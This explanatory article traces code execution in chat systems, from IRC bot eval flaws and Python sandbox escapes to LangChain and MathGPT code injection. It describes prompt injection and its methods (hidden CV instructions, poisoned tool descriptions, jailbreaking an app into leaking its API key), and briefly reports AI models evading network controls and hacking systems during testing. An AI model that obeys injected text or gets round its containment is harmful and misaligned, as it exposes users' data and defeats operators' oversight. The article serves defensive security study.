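# Chat systems that run code: from IRC bot eval bugs to sandbox escapes by AI agents

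## How a chat system comes to run code

A chat system is a program that reads people's messages and replies to them. Some chat systems also run code, or instructions in a programming language, to produce a reply. Bots on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a network of text channels, did this in the 1990s, and ChatGPT and its rivals do it today, usually with code written by a large language model. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes such a model as a neural network that takes in text and uses patterns learned in training to predict what text is likely to follow. Both the input and the output can be program code.

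Code can do whatever the computer allows the running program to do, so both users and attackers want to run it in chat systems. Security engineers call it arbitrary code execution when an outsider can run code of their choice on a system, and remote code execution when the outsider does so over a network. Allowing this is among the most serious flaws in most software, but it may be the feature customers pay for in a chat system with a code tool.

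### Data and code

Suppose someone in a chat channel types 12*(3+4) and a bot has to reply with the answer. The bot receives the message as a string of eight characters. One way to get the answer, 84, is to parse the string. The programmer defines a small grammar of numbers, arithmetic signs and brackets. The parser splits the string into those pieces, works out that the bracketed sum comes first, adds 3 and 4, and multiplies the result by 12. Anything outside the grammar produces an error message. The bot's code examines the string as data and never runs any of it.

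The other way takes one line of code. Many programming languages have a feature named eval, which runs a string of text as program code. In Python, 12*(3+4) is a valid expression, so eval also returns 84, and users cannot tell the two bots apart from that reply. The parser rejects messages that are not arithmetic, but eval runs any valid Python expression, including ones that read files, delete them or open network connections. The programmer wanted only a calculator, but anyone in the channel can now run Python code with the bot's own access to the computer.

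Programmers make this choice often. The Real Python tutorial *eval()* lists evaluating users' mathematical expressions first among the function's common uses. The Python documentation's *Built-in functions* page now warns that eval "executes arbitrary code" and that calling it on untrusted input creates vulnerabilities. In May 2024, a developer with the user name DanielRuf (2024) pointed out in a bug report that the manual had no such warning. A blog post about code-injection flaws caused by generative AI had alerted the developer.

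A programmer can keep eval but try to hide the dangerous parts of the language from it. Python allows the programmer to replace the table of built-in functions available to the string, but according to the Python documentation this "is not a security mechanism", since the code can still get at the originals. Python Security, a set of notes on the language's security model, explains that Python does not separate more trusted code from less trusted code and has many features for inspecting a running program from within. Anyone who can run arbitrary Python therefore has, in effect, full access to the system. The notes recommend putting the whole interpreter inside a sandbox instead of building a sandbox inside the interpreter.

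A simpler fix for the calculator, suggested by Real Python, is to define a mini-language for arithmetic and reject whatever its parser does not recognise. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of types of software weakness, similarly advises in *CWE-95*, its entry for "eval injection", rewriting the program so that it does not need eval and accepting only input that matches an allowlist, a list of what is known to be good. A program that looks for bad input instead is likely to miss some. Even with a parser, hostile input can still exhaust the program's memory or processor time, but a crashed bot is a much smaller loss than a computer under someone else's control.

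### Who writes the code

With the calculator bot, the user writes the code and wants it run. Any harm falls on someone else, usually the operator or the other people in the channel.

Language models added a longer route to running code, in which the user asks for something in ordinary words, a model writes the code, and software around the model runs it. Developers built this partly because models are unreliable at arithmetic. Park explains in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* that a model answers by generating the most likely next word, so the system turns the question into a script and has the computer do the calculation. A tool that runs model-written code and returns the result to the model is called a code interpreter.

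The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or fetching a page. The surrounding software, not the model, carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. A language model that calls tools and acts on their results in a loop is an agent.

Software that passes a model's output to eval is open to its users in much the same way as the IRC bot was. The user no longer types the Python, but writes the prompt from which the model produces it, and a carefully worded prompt can often produce the program the user wants. MITRE's current entry on eval injection, dated April 2026, lists the weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning technology.

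A model may follow instructions that didn't come from the user. When it summarises a web page or sorts someone's email, it reads text by strangers, and a stranger can plant instructions there. If the model follows them and has a code tool, it writes code for the stranger, which may hurt the user even though the user asked for nothing harmful.

In the most recent cases, the model acted without instructions from a hostile person. A model may pursue access that nobody asked for, either to finish a task or for reasons its developers have to reconstruct afterwards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models under test getting around the controls that kept them off the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.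 A filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions would not catch these cases.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model reads and wrongly treats as instructions. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022. At the time, companies were building products on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by joining their instructions to the user's text and sending the model the combined string. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) collected examples in which a sentence added by the user overrode the developer's instructions, and compared them with SQL injection, an old flaw in which the contents of a web form end up inside a database command.

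Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. According to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, this is because a model has no separate place for data and for instructions. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

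Researchers can measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building this separation into a model's architecture, uses 9,160 pairs, each containing an instruction and data for it. The experimenters insert an unrelated instruction, the probe, into either the instruction or the data and compare the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out probes in the instruction and ignores them in the data. Separation in a model is therefore a matter of degree, whereas the calculator's parser is built so that its input always stays data.

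Injection is direct when the user writes the overriding text and indirect when the text arrives in a web page, a file or a tool's result. *Skill-Inject* (2026) distinguishes the two by who wrote the text. In the indirect form, a third party's content reaches a victim who is doing an ordinary task. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score applicants' CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. A tool's description can also carry an injection. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a model reads the descriptions of all its loaded tools to choose among them, so a poisoned description can affect its behaviour even if the tool never runs.

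Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. They argued that having a model process untrusted retrieved text is analogous to executing arbitrary code. David C thinks it is a mistake to treat prompt injection as a form of code injection, and prefers to see the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone without those privileges can trick into acting on their behalf.

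The two views conflict less than they seem to. Greshake and colleagues describe the consequence, that a stranger can control what the system does by supplying text. David C addresses the remedy, where the comparison with code injection is misleading because it encourages developers to wait for an equivalent of the parameterised query that may never come. David C advises planning for the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. For a model with a code interpreter, that means assuming the attacker can run code wherever the interpreter runs.

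The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a similar approach, in which developers design systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people can and will produce malicious output. The older rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs, supports this approach.

### What a sandbox is for

A company that sells a code interpreter has to assume that its customers will run anything they like. In the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, OpenAI calls running code inside the sandboxed Python interpreter "an intended product feature". A report of code execution qualifies only if the code ran outside the sandbox. This rule was in place by November 2024, when Willison quoted it in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*.

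*Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated several of the model's refusals as security rules and showed how easily they could be bypassed. A commenter who claimed to have helped build the feature likewise replied that neither the model nor the Python interpreter was ever meant to be a security boundary, and that users were supposed to be able to see and run code. The limits that protected other people, such as the lack of internet access, were enforced outside the model and interpreter.

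A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to limit what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The host is the computer and operating system that the sandbox runs on. The kernel is the central part of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Programs access these by sending the kernel requests called system calls.

Sandbox designs differ mainly in which kernel handles the sandboxed code's system calls. A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest but that still share the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a microVM is a virtual machine reduced to fewer features so that it runs faster and gives attackers less to exploit. A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is a program that handles the sandbox's system calls itself, so few of them reach the host's kernel.

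Egress is network traffic leaving the sandbox. It matters because code that has read a secret needs some way to send it out. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites Microsoft's security team as recommending deterministic blocks on egress, fixed rules that apply regardless of what the model has read.

A sandbox escape happens when code or an agent gains access that the sandbox was meant to deny. The term is vague unless the writer specifies whether the access was to the host, the network or other users' data. Hostile code can also do harm without escaping. Park points out that it can alter the documents a user uploads, because they are stored inside the sandbox.

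The same few lines of Python can be ordinary use if a customer asked for them, or an attack if text on a web page prompted them. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* offers rewards for reports of harmful actions by the company's agents. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, these include cases in which an attacker's text hijacks an agent, provided that the attack works at least half the time.

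### Four questions

The same four questions apply to every public case, from the IRC bots onward: who wrote the code, what boundary contained it, what the code could reach, and what fixed the flaw.

The user may write the code, or a model may write it at the user's request, under the influence of a third party's text, or to gain access that nobody wanted it to have. Knowing which of these happened helps to establish who was at risk and whether checking the input could have helped. Some systems have no boundary around the code. The calculator bot, for example, runs as an ordinary process with all the access its owner gave it. A system whose only safeguard is an instruction telling the model to behave also has no boundary.

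The seriousness of a case usually depends on what the code could reach. Arbitrary code execution gives an attacker very little in an empty sandbox with no outbound network access, but it can give them everything on a machine that holds passwords or other people's files.

These flaws differ most in how they are fixed. Replacing eval with a parser removes the flaw for good. Developers patch a hole in a sandbox, and it often gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A hole is called a zero-day if no fix exists when someone finds or uses it. Prompt injection has no complete fix so far, and developers mostly respond to a case of it by reducing what the model's tools can reach.

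## IRC bots that evaluated their users' input

Supybot, an IRC bot from the early 2000s, has a Math plugin with three commands (calc, icalc and rpn) that work out expressions people type in a channel. All three passed the text to Python's eval after a filter had tried to remove anything dangerous. Limnoria, a later fork of Supybot, inherited the commands. Its maintainer, Lorentz (2019), wrote of this use of eval in the project's advisory, *math eval vulnerability*, "Everyone knows this is a bad idea," adding that it had seemed good enough.

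### A filter in front of eval

The plugin already had the three commands when it was renamed in 2003, so strangers' messages had been reaching eval for at least sixteen years when a user called b1tninja found a way past the filter on 9 November 2019. Lorentz confirmed that the trick let a user read the bot's internal data and could also hang the bot with a long evaluation. Lorentz wrote that running arbitrary code might also be possible, but had tried and not found a way.

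The flaw became CVE-2019-19010. Its catalogue description, which the vulnerability database Vulners reproduces, stays close to the advisory: a remote user with no privileges can obtain information or "possibly" do something else, which the entry doesn't specify. The severity score of 9.8 out of 10 goes further, rating the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. High damage to integrity means that an attacker can alter data, which Lorentz had not confirmed. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-19010*, the listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats the 9.8, labels the flaw critical and names three releases of Fedora Linux as affected.

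The number is defensible as a worst case, since nobody had shown that the trick could not lead to more, but it is a poor guide to what anyone did with the bug. Vulners also lists a forecast 0.4% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw.

Lorentz released a fixed version of Limnoria on the day of the discovery. Operators who couldn't update could unload the plugin or disable the three commands for everyone. Supybot got no fix because no one maintained it anymore.

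### Working out 2+3*4 without eval

Lorentz repaired the commands by replacing eval with a hand-written evaluator. For parsing, Lorentz used Python's standard library, which can turn Python code into a tree that shows how its parts fit together, without running the code.

For 2+3*4, the top of the tree is an addition, with the number 2 on its left and a multiplication of 3 and 4 on its right. The evaluator starts at the top and checks each item against a list of what it permits. Addition is on the list, so the evaluator works out the value of each side. The left side is the number 2. The right side is a multiplication, which is also on the list, and both of its parts are numbers, so the evaluator multiplies them to get 12. It then adds 2 and 12, and the bot replies 14.

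Suppose the message contains an instruction to open a file. This is valid Python, so the parser builds a tree from it. But the evaluator has no rule for the function being called and no other code that can open a file, so the user gets an error message and the file is not opened.

Other projects contain similar code. The calculator in csbot, another IRC bot, raises an error for any kind of item the programmer did not provide for. lib5c, a Python library, has a table of only seven operators. The current source code of Limnoria's plugin, by Fincher, McCoy and Lorentz, permits more. It also accepts names from a fixed list of functions and constants, and reports that any other name is not a defined function.

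One omission from the old filter exposed the bot's data, but if Lorentz leaves a function such as cosine out of the evaluator's list, a user finds it missing and reports it.

Even permitted arithmetic can fill the computer's memory, because a few stacked powers can produce an enormous whole number. The calc command therefore works in floating point, where every number takes up the same space and anything beyond about 1.8 × 10^308 produces an error. Very large results may therefore be inexact. The icalc command allows whole-number arithmetic, but it can tie up the processor, so only users the operator has marked as trusted may run it. A check added to Limnoria in September 2022 also stops icalc early when a result is too large.

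None of this was specific to IRC. LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, later had the same calculator flaw, except that a language model wrote the expression being evaluated.

### Messages that mIRC evaluates twice

mIRC is an IRC program for Windows with its own scripting language, and many people have written bots in it. These bots could run a stranger's code even if their authors had never heard of eval. WikiChip's *mSL Injection*, a tutorial on the problem, traces most cases to double evaluation. When a script runs a command, mIRC first replaces any variables in it with their values. A few commands, such as the one that sets a timer, take a second command to run later, and mIRC evaluates that one again when its time comes. If a script has put a user's message into the second command, the message goes in as text the first time and comes out as code the second.

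A reminder bot is especially vulnerable because it stores what someone typed and repeats it later. In WikiChip's examples, users could make such a bot disconnect or give up its registered nickname. Other examples leaked the bot's password, one of them through a calculator command, because mIRC's arithmetic function also looks up variables. Two functions for reading files treated the file's contents as code by default, so a greeting that a user had saved could run when the bot next read it.

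The fixes are small, but the script's author has to remember them every time. One is to encode the user's text, so that the second evaluation only decodes it back into the original message. mIRC 7.44 added a built-in function for this, named "unsafe" so that beginners would not take it for a guarantee. The file functions have an option that turns evaluation off. For the calculator, WikiChip suggests rejecting messages that contain variables or function names. The same kind of filter failed in Limnoria, though it had to cover a much larger language there.

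WikiChip also describes an attack that doesn't require messaging the bot. Some scripts post the title of a web page or the name of the song now playing. If that text contains a line break, the IRC server treats whatever follows as a new command from the bot's owner. Indirect prompt injection similarly hides instructions in outside content, but a script can completely prevent the IRC attack by stripping line breaks before it sends anything.

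Some bots offered eval as a command. pbot, an IRC bot written in PHP, had a command that passed its argument to eval. The security company Rapid7 distributes a module for Metasploit, a toolkit for testing attacks, that uses this command to run commands on the bot's computer. According to the module's description, Jay Turla analyzed the bot, and the module was tested successfully on Ubuntu 10.04 and Windows XP. The description doesn't mention a fix.

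Some IRC bots were malware from the start. Criminals used channels to direct botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers, and each bot ran its controller's code on someone else's computer. Botnets also affected ordinary bots such as Geordi, which runs C++ programs. According to Geordi's installation notes, some networks automatically expel anyone who posts a botnet command. Any user could make Geordi print such a command, so its operators can give it a list of phrases it must not print.

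### Bots built to run code

Geordi is designed to let strangers run code. People discussing C++ in a channel type a few lines, and the bot compiles them, runs the program and posts the output. A list of permitted operators would be useless here because the bot is meant to show what the whole language does, so the protection has to come from the environment in which the program runs.

Early Geordi relied on ptrace, the Linux feature that debuggers use to watch and control another process. According to the package description in Linux Mint's *geordi*, ptrace kept malicious code from altering files or consuming excessive resources. The older installation notes describe two further steps. At startup, the bot uses chroot to make one directory look like the entire file system to itself and everything it runs. Chroot requires root, the all-powerful account on a Linux machine. Starting an IRC bot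 as root "should make one seriously nervous", in the notes' words, so the bot switches to an account with few rights before it answers its first message.

Geordi later moved to Docker, which runs programs in containers, and seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts the system calls a process can make. According to the manual, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *geordi*, most system calls are disabled. The manual's sample programs include several attacks and their results. The operating system kills an endless loop. A program that keeps requesting memory gets 188 MiB, one that tries to start copies of itself is blocked, and one that writes endlessly hits a file size limit. The bot also shows only the first 300 characters of the first line of output, which keeps programs from flooding the channel.

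HackEso, a bot in a channel for people who invent deliberately strange programming languages, lets anyone there run Linux commands or change what its own commands do. Esolang's *HackEso*, the community's own description, gives each command's limits as about 30 seconds, restricted memory and no network access. To bring in a file from the web, users call a special download command that runs partly outside the sandbox, so the code inside never needs its own connection.

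Users' changes to the bot's main directory persist between commands, and nobody has reset the directory since the bot started in 2009. A version-control system records each change with the nickname of the person who made it and the command they gave. The command that restores an earlier state runs partly outside the sandbox, so it still works after someone has broken everything inside. The sandbox protects the host, but a stricter sandbox could not also protect users from each other, because the community wants its members to be able to change shared files. The version history provides that protection.

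HackEso, a bot that mostly serves jokes, runs each command under User-mode Linux, a Linux kernel that works as an ordinary user-space program. User-mode Linux runs inside a container, which runs inside a virtual machine at a hosting company. Esolang describes this as "arguably four nested levels of logical Linux systems". Someone who broke out of User-mode Linux would still have to escape the container.

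### The end of pysandbox

Python programmers kept looking for a lighter way to run untrusted Python safely inside an ordinary Python program. Python had once offered this in two modules, rexec and Bastion. In a message that Coghlan (2013) answered on the Python developers' mailing list, Christian Tismer recalled that people had thought the modules useful and quite safe until someone proved them completely broken, around 2003. Python then dropped them.

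In February 2009, according to the dates in pysandbox's project notes, a programmer called Tav challenged Python's developers to break a new sandbox, and they soon did. Victor Stinner, one of those developers, thought the idea worth saving, so he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. Stinner (2013) later wrote that the aim was to build it into CPython, the standard version of Python, once it was safe and stable.

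The design kept trusted and untrusted code in the same interpreter and hid the dangerous objects from the untrusted code. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) described an allowlist for built-in functions and a blocklist for objects' attributes (the values and functions attached to them).

An IRC bot on a French Python channel ran users' code in pysandbox, and its main users were people trying to break it. According to *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013), someone found three months after the first release that sandboxed code could escape by altering the table of built-in functions. Stinner blocked the usual ways of changing such a table, then blocked another that someone found. More holes were found seven months later. The time limit also had to be removed, because it did not stop long calculations in the parts of Python written in C.

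In autumn 2013, contestants in a security contest that included pysandbox as a target found two more vulnerabilities in it in less than a day. One let sandboxed code read files on the host's disk, one line at a time, through error messages. The other used Python's features for inspecting a running program to reach the trusted side of the interpreter. Stinner fixed both in version 1.5.1 and then abandoned the project, calling it "broken by design".

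The first of those holes mattered most to Stinner. The function behind it compiles code and is not meant to open files, but when compilation fails, Python reads the file to print the offending line. Blocking the functions that open files was therefore not enough, because an unrelated function could give access indirectly. Ruling out other such functions would require an audit of all of Python. Two directories of Python 3.4 alone held more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug anywhere could be enough to escape the sandbox.

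Stinner also argued that the protections had made the sandbox nearly useless. Each fix removed some ordinary feature of Python, such as deleting an entry from a dictionary, the language's basic lookup table. Work had begun on a version that ran the untrusted code in a separate process, which made it easier to limit time and memory, but passing objects between the two processes was awkward. Stinner wrote that pysandbox could not be used in practice for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)". A small evaluator like the one Lorentz later wrote for Limnoria can do such arithmetic without a sandbox.

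The consequences could have been wider than one chat channel. Several companies had asked Stinner about using pysandbox on their websites, and Tismer (2013) was about to put it into production before noticing its flaws. The project's page now gives the same advice as the Python Security notes: "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!"

### What Python's developers recommended instead

Stinner's message drew a long discussion. Hardly anyone defended pysandbox, but people disagreed about what had gone wrong and what to use instead.

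Josiah Carlson, whose message Coghlan (2013) quoted in full, blamed Stinner's decision to start with a complete Python and remove dangerous things one at a time, because each repair only led to the next hole. Carlson would have defined what was safe and exposed only that, and he accepted that this more or less meant writing a new interpreter. Limnoria's evaluator follows the same reasoning, which works for arithmetic because it is easy to know everything an operation like addition can do. Whoever writes an allowlist for a whole language needs the same knowledge of every item on it, and the hole in the compile function shows how hard that is for a compiler that prints helpful error messages.

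Nick Coghlan, another Python developer, thought the interpreter was the wrong place to enforce a sandbox. Coghlan (2013) wrote that the standard advice to people who wanted to sandbox Python had long been to run it in a separate process and use the operating system's own protections. The objection was that these protections differ between operating systems, so a program that relies on one system's won't run on another. This did not persuade Guido van Rossum, who created Python. "Honestly, I don't believe in portable security," van Rossum (2013) replied, and thanked Stinner for publishing a negative result.

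Maciej Fijalkowski (2013) pointed out that PyPy, an alternative version of Python, already had a working sandbox, which he said provided both the full language and security. According to PyPy's documentation, the untrusted code runs in a separate process, in a special build of PyPy that makes no system calls except to exchange messages with a controlling program. If the code tries to open a file, the build sends the controller a message naming the operation and the file, and waits for an answer. The controller can refuse, or it can supply a file from an imaginary directory, which the code reads as usual without touching the real disk.

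PyPy's sandbox leaves much less to check than pysandbox did. The untrusted code can use Python's inspection features freely because the trusted program runs in a separate process. Crashes are still a danger, because CPython has many obscure bugs that cause them, and with enough effort an attacker can turn almost any such crash into a way of taking over the process. PyPy's developers generate most of their C code automatically and argue that this leaves fewer lines to trust.

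Coghlan praised the design but also wanted the operating system's restrictions around it. In a message quoted by Fijalkowski (2013), Coghlan wrote that people who work on operating system and container security assume that attackers *will* get through any given sandbox, so they put another barrier behind it. Fijalkowski answered that the extra barrier would help only against crashes, since the inner process could do no input or output. Coghlan's position seems safer, because nobody could rule out crashes.

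PyPy's sandbox was also less convenient than Fijalkowski's first reply suggested. Stinner, who admitted never having looked at the sandbox, had heard that users must write their own rules for what the controller permits and that good rules are hard to write. Coghlan (2014) confirmed in *Reviving restricted mode?* that by default everything has to go through the controlling program. The documentation described the library for using the sandbox as experimental and unpolished. It now carries a warning that it covers an old, unmaintained version and that a replacement is in progress.

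People still tried to build sandboxes inside CPython. When another developer invited the mailing list to break one in April 2016, Stinner (2016) called the effort a waste of time in *Challenge* and pointed to pysandbox's collection of known escapes. Some newer bots follow the 2013 advice. Potti, an IRC bot that runs its users' Python, uses a copy of the interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, a format for running programs inside web browsers. That interpreter gives users' code a fake file system instead of a real one.

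In the 2013 discussion, Steven D'Aprano asked whether it would make sense to write a separate Python designed for sandboxing from the start. Monty, a small interpreter for Python code written by language models, is an attempt at this. It contains no part of CPython, and the code it runs can reach files or the network only through functions and directories that the surrounding program provides. Its developers still call it experimental. In *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) ran Monty, which supported a subset of Python, inside a second sandbox, WebAssembly.

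## MathGPT and LangChain: code written by a language model

Limnoria's calculator can work out 2+3*4, but it cannot answer "A shop buys 37 boxes of 48 eggs and 259 of the eggs break. How many are left?" Someone first has to turn the words into arithmetic, which a language model can do. Models are unreliable at doing the calculation themselves, so developers have the model write 37*48-259 and use Python to evaluate it. The app then replies 1,517.

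A small evaluator like Limnoria's could handle that line. Other questions need a loop or a function from a statistics library, so developers let the model write ordinary Python and passed it to Python's exec function, which runs whole programs, while eval runs a single expression.

Running code written by a language model brought back the calculator bot's flaw, because the code runs with the app's own access to the computer. Alt and colleagues describe a maths website that works this way, where an attacker's question could get the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

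### MathGPT

MathGPT was a public app of this kind, hosted on Streamlit, a platform for small web apps. GPT-3 turned each question into Python, the app ran it, and the visitor saw both the code and the answer. Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tested whether the app would also run code that had nothing to do with maths. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates his test to 28 January 2023.

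Stumpp used direct prompt injection to obtain the host's environment variables, which are settings that a computer passes to its programs. One of them was the app's API key for GPT-3, which an attacker could have used to spend the operator's whole budget. Stumpp also got the app to run a program that never finished, and the app stopped responding until the server restarted. MITRE mentions no access to other visitors' data.

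Stumpp reported the problem to the MathGPT and Streamlit teams, who filtered some prompts and replaced the key. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the same two measures. Replacing the key made the stolen copy useless, but the filter was a weak fix because it covered only selected prompts. Neither record includes a change to where the code ran. The Python code didn't need the API key to do calculations, so it could have run in a sandbox without the key, where no prompt could have made it reveal the key.

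Learn Prompting's tutorial *Code injection* later noted that MathGPT had been secured but did not explain how. It asks readers not to attack the app because its operators pay for every call.

### LangChain's calculators

LangChain offered the same design as a ready-made component called LLMMathChain. Any developer who put it behind a public web page had the same problem as MathGPT. The flaw, a code injection, was recorded as CVE-2023-29374 in April 2023. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package* (2023) credits a user called jxnl with finding it.

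Vulnerability databases differ on the fix and the affected versions. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) still listed no solution and counted only versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. Safety, another vulnerability database, records a fix in version 0.0.142, and Snyk lists all earlier versions as vulnerable. A developer who scanned a project against GitLab's list alone would get no warning about versions 0.0.132 to 0.0.141.

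The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10, the same as Limnoria's. The score is better justified here because LLMMathChain normally worked by running code. But it is still based on an attacker who can reach the app over a network without an account. That fits a public maths site, but not a researcher's laptop where only the owner asks questions.

PALChain, another LangChain component, also answered maths questions by passing model-written Python to exec. This flaw was recorded as CVE-2023-36095, again with a score of 9.8. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) lists 0.0.236 as the first safe version, more than ninety version numbers after LangChain repaired LLMMathChain. Liu, Deng and colleagues found the flaw and described it in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, which they presented at the CCS security conference in October 2024. They also reported CVE-2023-39659, which covers three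 LangChain functions that run unchecked code to answer questions about tables of data.

### The numexpr entry

LangChain received another entry, CVE-2023-39631, in September 2023. OSV's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) describes arbitrary code execution in LangChain 0.0.245 through the evaluate function of numexpr, a Python library that works out numerical expressions. Corgea's *Langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via the evaluate function* again gives the score as 9.8.

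LangChain very probably replaced exec with numexpr in LLMMathChain, although none of these entries confirms it. Numexpr does what LLMMathChain needed, and the vulnerable version came out after the exec fix. If it did make that change, LangChain replaced one function that evaluates strings with another that could also be made to run arbitrary code.

In response, LangChain made numexpr an optional extra from version 0.0.308, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023). OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) also links to a fix in numexpr itself. Making the library optional protects developers who never install it, but those who still want the calculator depend on numexpr's fix.

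Not all maths libraries refuse everything except arithmetic, as Lorentz's evaluator does. GitLab's *GHSA-p6x5-p4xf-cc4r* (2026) describes the same mistake in math-codegen, a JavaScript maths library that involves no language model. The library copied text from the user's expression into the body of a new function without checking it, so anyone who could submit an expression could run commands on the server.

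### How LLMSmith traced the flaws

To find out how common such flaws were, Liu and colleagues built a tool called LLMSmith and used it to search eleven toolkits, including LangChain. They looked for any function that takes a user's text, involves a language model, and ends by running code from the model or the user.

LLMSmith searches backwards from functions such as exec and eval. It finds the files that mention one of them, maps which functions in those files call which others, and identifies the caller. It then searches for that function's caller, and repeats this until it reaches a function that app developers use directly. In LangChain, one search led from exec through a Python tool and an agent to a function for asking questions about a spreadsheet file.

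The trail contains only function calls, so it shows that a user's text might reach exec, but the toolkit could still replace or restrict the text on the way. Tracking the data automatically would have been slow in a project as large as LangChain, which has over 1,600 Python files, so Liu and colleagues checked every trail by hand. They found 51 trails, of which 44 allowed arbitrary code execution. PyCG, an existing tool for mapping function calls, found 13 and had not finished analyzing LangChain after 24 hours.

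Most of the trails were short, averaging between two and six calls depending on the toolkit. The bugs were simple: the toolkits passed a model's output to a function that runs code, usually without checking it first.

The study reports 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE numbers, six with a score of 9.8. LLMSmith found vulnerabilities in all of the eleven except Auto-GPT, an early agent that ran its Python in containers.

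### Seventeen apps out of 51

Liu and colleagues then tested 51 public apps and successfully attacked 17. Of these, 16 allowed code execution (31% of the apps tested) and one allowed SQL injection. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) summarises an early version of the study, which reported 13 vulnerabilities in six toolkits. The conference version covers more toolkits, but both versions report 17 successful attacks on the 51 apps.

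The researchers had picked apps that used vulnerable functions, or whose descriptions resembled those of apps that did, so the figure is not an estimate for AI apps in general. On the other hand, many of the 51 could not have been attacked this way, because thirteen did not work properly and ten could not run code.

It was hard to tell whether an app ran code, because some models produced plausible output without running any. The researchers asked for results that could not be guessed, such as cryptographic hashes. Twenty apps passed this test, and 16 of them were vulnerable. Only two of the 51 apps had a protective measure around the code that stopped the attack.

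Fourteen of the 16 gave the researchers full control of the server under the app's account. On four of those they could also get root access, and two of the four were already running as root. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 apps whose source code was public but on only three of the other 27. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to attackers being able to read the public code, which suggests that the researchers missed flaws in some of the closed-source apps.

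An attacker who controls a shared server can also harm everyone else who uses it, whereas an ordinary prompt injection in a chat affects one conversation. The researchers ran their own copy of one app and altered its code to record the API keys that users typed in, while the app kept working normally. They also changed the answers that other users received.

### Why filters did not settle the matter

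MathGPT's operators filtered prompts, and other developers filtered the code that came back. Both kinds of filter failed in the LLMSmith tests.

A prompt filter has to recognise a dangerous request in ordinary language, but many different wordings can lead a model to write the same program. The researchers exploited seven of the 16 vulnerable apps without any special wording. They exploited another seven after first getting the model to disregard its instructions or its safety training.

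Some toolkits were partly protected by accident. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables of data, put each question inside a long template of instructions before sending it to the model. The attack was much shorter than the template, and the model often ignored or refused it. This made attacks less reliable but did not prevent them.

PandasAI also checked the code, using a sandbox its developers had written to limit the keywords and functions the generated Python could use. Liu and colleagues praise the developers for taking security seriously, but escaped the sandbox through Python's features for inspecting a running program, which had also allowed escapes from pysandbox ten years earlier. This led to two CVEs with scores of 9.8, and there was a third because the sandbox let code read and write files. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to documents and data, fixed a similar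 flaw, but the researchers got around the fix through a third-party library.

Filters also block harmless requests. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to repair CVE-2024-12911, a LlamaIndex flaw that let a model's database query create files on the host. The agent wrote a filter for dangerous words, which rejected a harmless query because a name in it contained one of them. LlamaIndex's developers had instead used a feature of the SQLite database that checks what a query is about to do. It refuses the dangerous action however the query is worded, and still allows ordinary reading.

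The nearest equivalent to that check for a whole programming language is a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Liu and colleagues thought traditional server sandboxes were too bulky for small apps and worried that strict limits would break useful functions. They still recommended isolating the process that runs the code and giving it as few permissions as possible, with prompt analysis as a further measure.

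### What developers changed

The developers of eight of the eleven toolkits answered Liu and colleagues within a day or two, but their fixes often took a long time. App developers' response times varied more. Some added protections within two hours, while seven reports were still unanswered when the study came out.

Most of the 2023 components remained. LangChain stopped requiring numexpr, but both LangChain and LlamaIndex kept functions that run generated code and warned developers to use them carefully. Streamlit also issued a warning. Warnings leave the decision to the app's developer, who may have chosen the toolkit to avoid thinking about such details.

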